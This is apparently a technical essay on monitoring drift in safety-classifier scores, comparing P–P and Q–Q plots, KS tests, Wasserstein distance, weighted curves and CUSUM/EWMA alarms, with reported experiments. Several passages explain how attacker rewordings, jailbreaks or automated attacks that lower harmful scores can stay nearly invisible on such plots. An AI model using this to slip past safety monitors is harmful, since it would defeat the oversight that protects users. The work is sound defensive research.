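Estimating the shift with R's model has the same limit. The usual method, maximum likelihood, estimates the shift as the value that makes the observed data most probable. When the samples are completely separated, a larger shift always makes the data slightly more probable, so no finite shift is best. Hothorn and Hornik note that the estimate may not exist in this case.

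The example has 20 scores from a normal distribution with mean −2 and 20 from one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true shift is 5, but R printed 6.65, which is just where the search stopped. The log-likelihood there was −119.85, and even an infinite shift could raise it only to −40 · log 20, or −119.83. Hothorn and Hornik then added a penalty that discourages extreme values, and the estimate became 4.72. This happens to be close to the true shift. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it would also have given 4.72 if the second mean had been 300.

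The test file *tests/csep.R* compares five random scores between 0 and 1 with the same five scores plus 2. According to comments in the file, the Wald confidence interval for the shift is "nonsense" and three other types of interval fail with warnings. The file also checks that the p-value matches that of the standard Wilcoxon test, so R can still establish that the samples differ, even though it can't estimate by how much. R's ppplot function computes its band from a Wald interval by default, according to the R Project's documentation, so it is best to ignore the band if the steps run along the edges of the plot.

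### Other measures that level off

Some common measures of difference, such as total variation distance, don't depend on the order of the scores but still level off. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. The KS statistic considers only sets of the form "all scores at or below z", so total variation is always at least as large, though neither can exceed 1. For the two normal distributions above, the measures are equal, so the second column of the table gives both.

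The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and averages the results. We can think of it as the amount of information one score gives about which set it came from, if both sets are equally likely. There are only two sets, so one score can give at most one bit of information, which is log 2 in natural logarithms. Once the distributions no longer overlap, every score shows which set it came from, and the divergence stays at log 2.

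*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) describes this problem in training neural networks to generate images. Training adjusts the network in small steps to bring its images closer to real ones, so it needs a measure that falls a little with each good step. As a simple example, the paper compares points spread evenly along a vertical line with the same points on a parallel line at a distance θ. The total variation distance is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than 0. Both drop to 0 only when the lines coincide, so neither shows whether a small step has brought the lines closer. Similarly, a developer who monitors drift can't tell from a measure that has levelled off whether live scores are still moving away.

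The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, is infinite for every θ other than 0 in the example of the two lines. For our two normal distributions it is δ²/2, which keeps growing as δ increases. However, the divergence depends on the exact height of each distribution's tail where the other has nearly all its scores. A sample of 1,000 scores has no data there once δ is large, so the estimate would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions about the tails.

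Two sets of scores can have no values in common and still produce a P–P curve close to the diagonal, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. A change in rounding can cause this. Suppose the evaluation scores are spread evenly over the even hundredths (0.02, 0.04 and so on) and the live scores over the odd ones. The total variation distance is 1 because the sets share no scores, but the P–P curve stays within about 0.02 of the diagonal because the live and evaluation scores alternate. In this case the P–P plot is the more sensible way to compare the two sets.

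### Measures that keep growing

To see how far apart two separated distributions are, we need a method that uses the scores themselves. The simplest is a Q–Q plot, which plots the two distributions' quantiles at each probability p against each other, in units of the score. In the normal example, the evaluation quantile is Φ⁻¹(p) and the live quantile is Φ⁻¹(p) + δ, so every point is on the line y = x + δ, which moves up steadily as δ increases.

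The points on a Q–Q plot also form a straight line, with a slope other than 1, if the live distribution has the same shape as the evaluation distribution but is wider or narrower. SAS's *Comparison of P-P Plots and Q-Q Plots*, a guide to comparing data with a theoretical distribution, notes that a reader can estimate the location and scale from the line's intercept and slope. On a P–P plot, a change in location or scale generally bends the curve.

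Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, turned the vertical distance on a Q–Q plot into a function of the score:

Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x.

If a fraction p of evaluation scores is at or below x, then Δ(x) is the live score with the same fraction of live scores at or below it, minus x. Adding Δ(x) to each evaluation score x gives the evaluation set the same distribution as live traffic. Doksum showed that Δ, now called the shift function, is essentially the only function with this property. In the normal example, Δ(x) equals δ for every x.

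The shift function is more informative than a single number when different parts of the distribution move by different amounts. In the opening example, pairing the March evaluation and live scores by rank, lowest with lowest and so on, gives shifts of 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.22. In April the shifts are 0.84, 0.88, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91. In May they are 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.92 and 0.91, and the jump after the third value comes from the new group of high scores.

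The average size of these shifts is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance we would have to move the scores in one set to match the other. It is 0.136 in March and 0.892 in April. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) explains that a P–P plot displays differences between CDFs, while a Q–Q plot and the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance both use differences between quantiles.

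For the two normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance equals δ. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots it beside the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a pair of normal distributions as their means move apart. The divergence flattens just below log 2, while the Wasserstein distance continues in a straight line. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance in the parallel-lines example is also the distance between the lines.

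### The cost of using the score scale

These methods can measure distance because they depend on the score scale, so their results change when the scale does. Suppose all live scores move from log-odds of 4 to log-odds of 8. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores is 4 in log-odds. In probability, the scores move from 0.982 to 0.9997, a distance of only 0.018. A move from log-odds of −2 to 2 is also a distance of 4 in log-odds, but it takes the probability from 0.119 to 0.881, a distance of 0.762, which is 43 times as large as in the first case.

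Probabilities therefore hide much of the movement of scores that are already close to 0 or 1, where many classifiers' scores cluster. A developer who plots probabilities on a Q–Q plot may find most of the points crowded into two corners. Log-odds spread these points out, but if software stores scores to three decimal places, 0.9997 becomes 1.000, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite. It is safer to save the difference between the two logits, u − s, before the software converts it to a probability.

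Neither scale shows how much a shift matters. If the threshold is 0.5, moving every item from log-odds of 4 to 8 changes no decisions, because the classifier flags them all either way. If the threshold is 0.99, or log-odds of about 4.6, the same move raises the flag rate from 0% to 100%. A large Wasserstein distance is a reason to check the flag rate near the threshold, but it can't replace that check.

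Quantiles in the tails are also noisy. Fisher explains that where scores are sparse, a small change in the cumulative proportion produces a large change in the quantile. With 1,000 scores from a standard normal distribution, the standard error is about 0.04 for the median but 0.12 for the 99th percentile. This noise alone often makes the last few points on a Q–Q plot stray from the line.

Doksum and Sievers, in *Plotting with confidence*, put a confidence band around the shift function to show which movements are larger than chance would produce. One version uses the KS statistic. If a fraction p of the evaluation set is at or below a given evaluation score, the band's limits there are the live quantiles at p − c and p + c, each minus that score. Here c is the width of the chance band on a P–P plot, which is 0.192 with 100 scores on each side. In the top fifth of the evaluation set, p + c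 is more than 1 and the band has no upper limit, and it likewise has no lower limit in the bottom fifth. The band therefore has both limits for only about 62% of the evaluation set, which rises to 88% with 1,000 scores on each side.

This is awkward for safety classifiers, since the rare high scores in live traffic may matter most. Doksum and Sievers offer a second band that is much narrower in the tails and somewhat wider in the middle. They tested both bands on 100 simulated scores from each of two normal distributions, the second with a higher mean and a wider spread. A constant shift can't explain the difference in spread, so no horizontal line should fit inside either band. The second band correctly ruled out a constant shift, but the band from the KS statistic did not.

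A Wasserstein distance is harder to test for significance than a KS statistic. The KS test can use the same significance threshold for any distribution of scores, but the usual Wasserstein test can't, because widely spread scores produce larger distances by chance than tightly packed ones. Ramdas and colleagues construct a version that can, by applying the distance to the ROC curve instead of the scores. But the ROC curve is the P–P curve rotated, so this version also stops growing when the samples separate. A developer who wants to keep the original distance can estimate its threshold by pooling the two sets, dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computing the distance, and repeating this many times. If messages from the same session are correlated, the developer should assign whole sessions to the groups instead of individual messages.

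While the distributions overlap, a P–P plot is often better than a Q–Q plot at showing differences in the middle. Fisher compared the psychological test scores of 25 patients with rapidly progressing cancer and 22 with slowly progressing cancer. The points on the Q–Q plot were close to a straight line, but the P–P plot showed a clear difference between the centres of the two distributions. Fisher cautioned that the samples were rather small. It makes sense to draw both plots, and to use the Q–Q plot to judge how far apart the distributions are when the P–P curve is close to the edges.

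### When safety-classifier scores would separate

The most likely cause of separation is an evaluation set that contains only harmful items. If the classifier is accurate and nearly all live traffic is harmless, most live scores are lower than most evaluation scores, so the curve rises steeply near the left edge and then follows the top. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the harmful evaluation items and 1% of harmless traffic. Just below the threshold, F is 0.10 and G is 0.99, so the curve passes through (0.10, 0.99) and the gap there is 0.89. A better classifier brings the curve closer to the top-left corner. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the curve would pass through (0.01, 0.999).

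Such a plot is almost useless for monitoring harmless traffic. If the typical harmless score rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the classifier would be much closer to flagging innocent users, but the curve would hardly move, because 0.2 is still lower than nearly all the harmful test scores. A P–P plot comparing harmless traffic with harmless test items would avoid this separation and show the change immediately.

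The second cause is a change of score scale in only one of the two datasets. Suppose a developer starts recording live scores as log-odds but keeps the old evaluation scores as probabilities. Any live item with a probability below 0.5 now has a negative score, so it falls below every evaluation score. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the curve jumps to the left and top edges, though neither the traffic nor the classifier has changed. A real change in traffic could produce the same P–P plot. A Q–Q plot reveals the mistake because one axis has values such as −7 and the other has none below 0.

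Most other changes don't separate the scores. An evaluation set usually includes harmless items, and if these score much like harmless live items, the two sets overlap even when their shares of harmful items are very different. A new topic or language may shift the scores of some traffic, but the rest still gets familiar scores. Ties also make separation less likely. If a classifier gives only scores of 0 and 1, the sets separate completely only when every evaluation item gets one score and every live item gets the other.

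If the curve reaches the edges for a good reason, the developer can make it useful again by comparing current traffic with a sample of recent traffic. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 on the evaluation set, 6 in last month's traffic and 8 in this month's. The largest gap between the evaluation set and live traffic grows only from 0.9973 to 0.9999, but the largest gap between the two months is 0.683, which is easy to see. One drawback is that the classifier's error rates were measured on the evaluation set, not on last month's traffic. Also, if the developer replaces the reference sample every month, a slow drift can continue for a year without producing a large gap.

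## Why a small harmful share barely moves the curve

A P–P plot can fail to show a change even when the two distributions overlap. Live traffic contains many harmless items and a few harmful ones, and the harmful ones affect the curve only in proportion to their share of the traffic. So a classifier can start to miss every harmful item while the plot barely changes.

Evaluation sets usually have a much larger harmful share than live traffic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast filter for harmful prompts, uses 15,568 harmful prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. The near-equal split keeps accuracy from looking good just because one class dominates. *Bloom* (2025) describes an AI agent that helps people change their habits. Before the field study, the developers tested the agent's safety filters on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples in each category of harm.

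### The curve before any drift

Let a be the harmful share of the evaluation set and π the harmful share of live traffic. Suppose that harmless items have the same score distribution in both, with CDF F₀, and that harmful items do too, with CDF F₁. Then

F(z) = (1 − a) · F₀(z) + a · F₁(z)

G(z) = (1 − π) · F₀(z) + π · F₁(z).

Suppose a classifier scores every harmful item above every harmless one, the evaluation set is half harmful, and live traffic is 1% harmful. At the highest harmless score, F₀ is 1 and F₁ is 0, so F is 0.5 and G is 0.99. The curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.99), then follows a nearly flat line to (1, 1). The gap between F and G at (0.5, 0.99) is 0.49, although the classifier makes no mistakes and nothing has drifted.

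If live harm doubles to 2%, the kink moves to (0.5, 0.98) and the gap shrinks to 0.48, so the plot looks slightly better even though the traffic has become worse. The gap would keep shrinking until half of live traffic was harmful, at which point the curve would lie on the diagonal.

Subtracting the two formulas gives the gap for any classifier:

G(z) − F(z) = (a − π) · (F₀(z) − F₁(z)).

The largest gap is therefore the difference in harmful share multiplied by the KS statistic between harmless and harmful items. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, F₀ − F₁ is 0.89 just below the threshold. The gap there is 0.44 when live traffic is 1% harmful and 0.43 when it is 2% harmful.

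### A limit on how far the curve can move

Suppose a share π of live items changes its scores and the rest of the traffic stays the same. Let R be the CDF of the items that stay the same, K the CDF of the changing items beforehand, and K′ their CDF afterwards. The live CDF goes from

G = (1 − π) · R + π · K

to

G′ = (1 − π) · R + π · K′,

so G′ − G = π · (K′ − K). Both K and K′ lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is never more than 1 in either direction, and G changes by at most π at any score. The evaluation set hasn't changed, so each score keeps its horizontal position on the plot. The curve therefore moves vertically by at most π.

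The proof holds however the scores change. They could all rise, all fall or scatter, or the items could be replaced with ones of a different kind. The same limit applies to samples, so if 30 of 10,000 live scores change, the curve moves by at most 0.003.

Suppose harmful items have log-odds scores of about 3 in both the evaluation set and live traffic, all harmless items score below 1, and the threshold is 2. Attackers then find a wording that lowers the scores of all live harmful items to 1. Recall on live traffic falls from 100% to 0%, but if 1% of the traffic is harmful, the curve moves by at most 0.01, and its kink rises from (0.5, 0.99) to (0.5, 1). The curve would look nearly the same if harmful traffic had stopped.

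Harmless items can move the curve much further than harmful ones because they make up most of the traffic. If a new language changes the scores of 5% of the traffic, all of it harmless, the curve can move by up to 0.05, which is five times as far as a complete loss of recall can move it.

Movements this small are also hard to distinguish from chance. Leong found in simulations that about 20% of traffic had to shift before a KS monitor using 100 scores at a time detected the change.

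### Comparing live traffic with earlier live traffic

Replacing the evaluation set with a reference sample of earlier traffic helps here, as it does when the distributions are separated. If both samples are 1% harmful, the curve lies on the diagonal. If the harmful share of live traffic then doubles to 2%, the curve passes through (0.99, 0.98). This point is only 0.01 below the diagonal, but the gap now grows as the traffic gets worse, and its direction correctly indicates that scores have risen.

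Leong's monitor uses this kind of baseline. It keeps the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream as a fixed reference and compares later scores with them. A reference sample this small may contain no harmful items. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 100 independently drawn items include one harmful item on average and have a 37% chance of including none.

The cost, as before, is that the plot no longer involves the evaluation set, so it can't reveal whether that set matches the traffic.

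### Separate curves for harmless and harmful items

A developer with labels can draw separate curves for harmless and harmful items. In the example where live harmful scores fall from 3 to 1, the harmful curve moves from near the diagonal to the left and top edges of the plot, and its largest gap from the diagonal becomes 1, because no harmless items dilute the change.

The harmless curve can be approximated closely without live labels when harmful traffic is rare. If G₀ is the CDF of harmless live scores, the limit derived above implies that G and G₀ differ by at most π. When 1% of traffic is harmful, plotting all live traffic against the harmless part of the evaluation set gives a curve within 0.01 of the correct one.

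To plot the harmful curve, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 random live items to find 100 harmful ones. Comparing those 100 with 500 harmful evaluation items would give a chance band extending 0.149 from the diagonal, which is narrow enough to reveal a collapse in recall but not a modest decline. The evaluation set can also contain less information than the same number of independent items would. *Reflex-Guard*, for example, expands 315 harmful queries in Bengali to 800 by paraphrasing, and paraphrases of the same query are likely to get similar scores.

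Labelling only the items that the classifier flags saves effort, but it misses harmful items whose scores have fallen below the threshold. Reviewers could instead sample from the whole score range, more heavily near the top, and weight each item to correct for its chance of selection. This finds harmful items faster if most of them still score high, but a single harmful item from the bottom of the range may represent thousands of others, which makes the curve noisy.

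### Reweighting the evaluation set

Another approach is to reweight the evaluation set so that its harmful share, a, matches that of live traffic, π. Each harmful evaluation item gets the weight π/a, and each harmless one gets (1 − π)/(1 − a). For a half-harmful set and 1% harmful traffic, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. If the evaluation set and live traffic differ only in their harmful share, the reweighted curve is the diagonal.

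The weights require an estimate of π, the harmful share. If the developer uses 1% and the true share is 2%, the curve for a classifier that ranks perfectly passes through (0.99, 0.98), as it does in the comparison with earlier traffic. An error in the estimate creates a gap of at most the same size.

A cheap way to estimate π is to use the flag rate, which is recall times π plus the false-positive rate times 1 − π. Solving for π gives

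π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

With a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of 1.89%, the estimate of the harmful share π is 1%. This calculation assumes that the recall and false-positive rate measured on the evaluation set still hold on live traffic, which is what the developer wants to check. In the example where recall falls from 100% to 0, the flag rate drops to 0 and so does the estimate of π. The harmful evaluation items then get no weight, and the curve stays within 0.01 of the diagonal. Labels from a random sample of traffic don't depend on this assumption, but they are slow to collect.

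Reweighting also makes the curve noisier, because the 500 harmless items in a set of 1,000 now determine nearly all of F. Even with unlimited live traffic, the chance band extends about 0.060 from the diagonal instead of 0.043.

### The top of the score range on a logarithmic scale

A developer can also plot the shares of items that score above z, 1 − F(z) and 1 − G(z), on logarithmic axes. In the comparison of 2% harmful traffic with an earlier sample that was 1% harmful, the point (0.99, 0.98) becomes (0.01, 0.02). The distance from 1% to 2% on a logarithmic scale is the same as from 10% to 20%, so the doubling is easy to see.

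The disadvantage is noise, because few items determine the curve's position at the top of the range. With 10,000 live scores, about 100 are in the top 1%, and the standard error of that share is about 10% of its value. The top 0.1% contains only about ten scores, which raises the standard error to about 32%. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009), a paper on distributions such as the masses of stars, warns that a similar logarithmic plot can have large scatter among its highest points. A logarithmic axis also cannot show 0, so the curve ends where one sample has no more scores.

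When harmful items leave the top of the range, this plot shows that the top has emptied but not where the items went.

### How many scores the comparison needs

For two live samples of equal size n, the 5% critical value for the KS statistic is 1.358 · √(2/n). It falls to 0.01, the gap between 1% and 2% harmful traffic, at n ≈ 36,900. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that published tables scale the statistic in different ways, so developers who use a table should check which scaling it follows.

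A more focused test compares the share of each sample that scores above a threshold chosen in advance. If the threshold separates harmful items from harmless ones perfectly, the shares are 1% and 2%. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 2,300 scores from each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These two figures correspond to different levels of statistical power. At a sample size of 36,900, the true gap equals the critical value. For continuous scores, the KS test then has roughly 90% power by a large-sample approximation, because chance can push the gap above that value at many points near the kink. For 80% power, it would need about 33,000 scores per side, still 14 times as many as the focused test.

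The difference grows as harm becomes rarer. The table uses the same two criteria for other cases in which the harmful share doubles.

| Change in harmful share | Largest gap | Scores per side for the gap to equal the KS critical value | Scores per side to compare shares above the threshold, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.1 | 370 | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 36,900 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.001 | 3.7 million | 23,500 |

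When the harmful share is a tenth as large, the KS test needs a hundred times as many scores, while the focused test needs only about ten times as many.

Large developers can easily collect tens of thousands of scores. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 200,000 production conversations for each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. With 200,000 independent scores per side, the KS critical value is 0.0043, which is small enough to detect a rise in the harmful share from 1% to 2%, but not one from 0.1% to 0.2%.

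Classifier errors increase the number of scores both comparisons need. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a rise in harmful share from 1% to 2% increases the flag rate from 1.89% to 2.78%. Detecting that change by comparing flag rates takes about 4,500 scores per side. If the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of harmless and harmful items is 0.89, the KS test needs about 46,600.

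The focused test is more sensitive because it measures only the share of scores above one threshold. If scores for harmless content rose a lot but stayed just below the threshold, the test would not detect the change, while a P–P plot of the same two samples would show it clearly, so it makes sense to use both.

### Giving the ends of the plot more weight

The KS test needs so many scores because it applies the same limit along the whole curve, although chance moves some parts more than others. If the two distributions are equal, the standard error of the gap at p is

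√(p(1 − p)) · √(1/m + 1/n)

for samples of m and n scores. The first factor is 0.5 at the centre of the plot and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. A limit wide enough for the centre is therefore much too wide for the top of the score range, where harmful items usually are.

In 1983 the statistician Michael introduced a stabilised P–P plot, which makes the noise about equal everywhere. It replaces each cumulative proportion u on both axes with

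S(u) = arcsin(√u) / 90°,

with the arcsine in degrees. The new values still run from 0 to 1, but the scale is stretched near both ends and compressed in the middle. A point at (0.99, 0.98) moves to (0.936, 0.910), so its gap grows from 0.01 to about 0.027. Between 0.50 and 0.49, a gap of the same original size shrinks to about 0.006.

Michael designed the plot for comparing one sample with a theoretical distribution. VSNi's *Probability Plots*, a help page for the statistics program Genstat, describes a band for this version that points are about equally likely to fall outside anywhere along the plot. The transformation also works for two samples, because it makes the noise in each sample's cumulative proportions roughly constant. With 10,000 scores on each side, the gap of 0.027 is about six standard errors.

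*Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* measured how much this helps. It tested whether data came from a power law, a distribution with a long upper tail, or from a version with the top cut off. The stabilised test stretched only the upper end of the plot. With 99 data points and a cut-off that removed the top 4% of the distribution, the ordinary KS test detected the difference 20% of the time and the stabilised one 77%. These rates fell to 3% and 15% when the cut-off removed the top 1%, and were 6% and 7% when it removed the top 0.25%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A sample of 99 points from the full power law would have an average of about 0.25 points in that top 0.25%, so there was almost nothing for the transformation to magnify.

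The weighted gap that Ledwina and Zagdański call the comparison curve is

(p − G(F⁻¹(p))) / √(p(1 − p)),

and it is positive where the P–P curve lies below the diagonal. At p = 0.99 the denominator is 0.0995, so a gap of 0.01 becomes about 0.10. If the curve is multiplied by √(mn/(m + n)), its standard error is about 1 at any fixed p when the distributions are equal and the samples are large. Its height then shows roughly how many standard errors the gap is from 0.

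This version is unstable near the ends, where a few reference scores determine F⁻¹(p). Ćmiel and Ledwina (2025), in *Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples*, explain that the problem is worst when the sample sizes are very unequal, such as 1,000 evaluation items and a million live ones. They recommend using quantiles of the combined sample instead. The curve at each pooled quantile is the difference between F and G, again divided by √(p(1 − p)). For samples of equal size with harmful shares of 1% and 2%, the kink is at p = 0.985, and the weighted gap there is 0.082.

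For a one-sided test based on the pooled curve, with 120 scores in each sample, Ledwina and Zagdański obtained a 5% critical value of 2.76 by simulation. If we take 3 as a rough critical value for a two-sided test, the true weighted gap reaches it with about 2,700 scores in each sample, compared with 36,900 for the ordinary KS test. Weighting recovers most of the focused test's advantage without a threshold chosen in advance.

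Ćmiel and Ledwina also divide the pooled scores into ten equal parts and calculate a separate 95% chance band for each. They compared how quickly 101 neurones of one type and 48 of another respond in cats' visual cortex. The curve left its band in the lowest two tenths and the highest tenth, although their test of the whole distribution was not significant at the 5% level. An earlier analysis of the nine deciles had found no significant differences either. Such plots help locate a possible change, but ten separate bands give more chances of a false alarm than one.

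### What weighting cannot restore

Weighting doesn't fix a poor choice of baseline. With a half-harmful evaluation set, the kink is at p = 0.5, where √(p(1 − p)) is also 0.5. The comparison curve divides the gap by this value, which doubles it, so a rise in live harm from 1% to 2% changes the curve's value from −0.98 to −0.96. Michael's plot stretches the vertical axis near 1, and the same rise moves the kink down from 0.936 to 0.910. Both plots still show closer agreement between the evaluation set and live traffic as live harm rises.

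Nor can weighting make up for a lack of harmful items in the sample. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, studies the case where a small share ε of one sample shifts upwards by μ:

G(z) = (1 − ε) · F(z) + ε · F(z − μ).

As the samples grow, the KS test loses all power if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. The higher criticism test, which divides the gap by √(p(1 − p)) at pooled quantiles, can still detect the change if μ is large enough. For normally distributed scores, in the limit of large samples, it detects the change whenever any test can.

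But even the best possible test, one that already knows F, ε and μ, fails below a certain boundary. If 10 of 10,000 scores shift upwards, the large-sample formula, used as a rough guide, puts that boundary at a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. With a smaller shift, the ten scores are too hard to distinguish from the ordinary high scores around them.

Weighting can't show why the top of the score range has emptied. If the earlier sample was 1% harmful, the curve comparing it with live traffic passes through (0.99, 1) whether attackers have lowered all their harmful items' scores from 3 to 1 or stopped sending harmful items. The comparison curve is about −0.10 there in both cases, so someone has to read and label some of the low-scoring traffic to find out which happened.

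## Controlled experiments with alarms on safety-classifier scores

The main controlled experiments on safety-classifier scores test automatic alarms based on the KS statistic, the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal on a P–P plot. They don't test people reading the plot, so they give only indirect evidence about how well that works. A reader might see where on the score scale the traffic had changed, which the alarm doesn't show, but might also overlook a gap of 0.05 that would set off a sensitive alarm. The experiments also compare current traffic with earlier traffic, not with an evaluation set.

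### A moving window of scores

Leong's monitor compares a fixed reference sample with a window of the latest scores. The sample and the window are the same size, either 100 or 200 scores. When a new score arrives, the monitor drops the oldest score from the window and recomputes the KS statistic. It raises an alarm if the statistic is above a fixed threshold.

The 5% critical value for two samples of 100 scores is 0.192, but that would be too low for a monitor that makes hundreds of comparisons. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. In one test with 100 scores on each side, the level was 0.292. Levels set this way are imprecise, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends almost entirely on the top two.

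The main experiment, from June 2026, covers four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models about a hundred times larger. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and harmful prompts altered by an automated attack. With two window sizes and 20 random seeds, this made 800 runs.

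In 732 runs (91.5%), the first alarm came at or after the change. In the other 68, it came while all the prompts were still harmless. Leong also paired each run with a control stream of 500 harmless prompts, and 45 of these controls set off an alarm. Excluding runs with an early alarm or an alarm in the control leaves 694 (86.8%), which Leong calls control-validated detections. All 800 runs eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were all false alarms rather than missed changes.

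The mean delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. At the time of a typical alarm, changed items made up about 40% of the smaller window and 23% of the larger one. The smaller window detects an abrupt change slightly sooner, but a larger window can detect a change that affects a smaller share of traffic.

The table gives the mean delay, in items, across both window sizes for each classifier and kind of change. It also gives the share of control streams that set off an alarm.

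| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Automated attack | Alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The alarm went off after more than twice as many paraphrases with the two larger classifiers as with DeBERTa, but after fewer prompts from the automated attack. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor tuned on one classifier will respond as quickly on another.

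Overall, 5.6% of the 500-item controls set off an alarm. At that rate, a stream of 10,000 items would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm if successive 500-item stretches were independent. The 5.6% may also be an underestimate, because Leong drew the controls from the same pool of prompts as the streams used to set the alarm level.

### What set off the alarms

Most of the changed prompts were harmful, and all the earlier ones were harmless. The alarm therefore detects a change in the mix of prompts in the stream, which Leong states is not the same as detecting a loss of accuracy.

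A classifier that makes no mistakes would set off the alarm especially fast. Suppose it scores every harmless prompt below every harmful one, and the alarm level is 0.292. If we ignore chance differences, the alarm goes off once 30 of the 100 prompts in the window are harmful, because the gap is then 0.30. If another classifier gives half of the harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones, only the other half contribute to the gap, so the alarm doesn't go off until 59 of the 100 prompts are harmful.

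Some of the changed prompts weren't harmful. Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, and in 200 of the 300 long texts the harmful passage came after that point. The classifiers received only the harmless text before it, yet the rate of control-validated detection for this change was between 78% and 95%, depending on the classifier, because the monitor detected unfamiliar harmless text.

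The language model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes refused, and its refusal went into the stream in place of the paraphrase. In a sample of 50, about 14–20% were refusals. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify made little difference in a small rerun. The mean delay fell from 38.0 to 37.8 items for DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard 3.

Leong also found that the code for the KS statistic mishandled ties. It counted reference scores at or below a value but window scores strictly below it. If 60% of the scores in two identical samples were exactly 0, the computed gap between them would be at least 0.6. Scores from safety classifiers often tie near 0, so the fault could have been serious.

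Leong corrected the code and reran all 800 cases. The alarm's timing changed in 92 of them, 90 of which involved Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, and the alarm came two items later on average in those cases. The rate of control-validated detection rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%. Developers of such monitors can check for this fault by comparing a sample with itself, which should give a KS statistic of exactly 0.

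### When only part of the traffic changes

In the main experiment, every new item after the change was a changed one. This is the easiest case for a KS alarm, because a change in a share π of the traffic can move the live CDF by at most π. If only 10% of the traffic changes, the gap won't reach an alarm level of 0.292 unless chance adds a great deal to it.

A larger reference sample can help the monitor detect a change. In one of Leong's tests on DeBERTa, the window held 100 scores, and the share of paraphrased harmful prompts rose to 30% over 50 items and stayed there. With a reference sample of 100 scores, the alarm level was 0.292, just below the largest gap that a 30% change can be expected to produce, and the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With a reference sample of 500 scores, the alarm level fell to 0.187, and the monitor detected the change in all 10.

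The KS monitor detected a small change as often as a test that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, and did so sooner, when both used 500 reference scores. In Leong's earlier comparison, the accumulating test had seemed better at detecting small changes, but it had used 500 reference scores while the KS monitor used 100.

A KS window is weak at detecting small, lasting changes because it drops older items. If 4% of traffic changes, a window of 100 holds about four changed items, however long the change has lasted. A running sum can use every changed item so far. The best-known version is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which uses CUSUM to monitor a model's fairness, explains that the method adds up small deviations and so catches gradual drift that a single comparison would miss.

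To detect rising scores, CUSUM takes each new score, subtracts the normal average and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below 0, it resets to 0. Suppose the normal average is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.01. In normal traffic the total tends to fall by 0.01 per item, so it stays near 0. If 4% of items start to score 0.95, the average rises to 0.086 and the total grows by about 0.026 per item, reaching around 26 after 1,000 items. An alarm level of 10, for example, would be far above the usual fluctuations but well below this total.

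An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a similar detector that gradually reduces the influence of older scores. It combines each new score with the previous average. With a weight of 0.05 on each new score, an item's score keeps about 8% of its original influence after 50 more items.

Leong compared these detectors in a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts. Each stream had 5,000 items, with a constant share of changed items. The table gives the smallest share of changed items that each detector found in at least 80% of streams, and the detection delay at that share.

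| Detector | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Changed items by then | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 items | about 73 | 1,421 items |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 items | about 37 | 88 items |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 items | about 37 | 97 items |

At a 12% share, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, while the KS monitor detected it in 55% of them. CUSUM takes longest to detect the smallest changes, but it needs fewer changed items than the KS monitor to raise an alarm.

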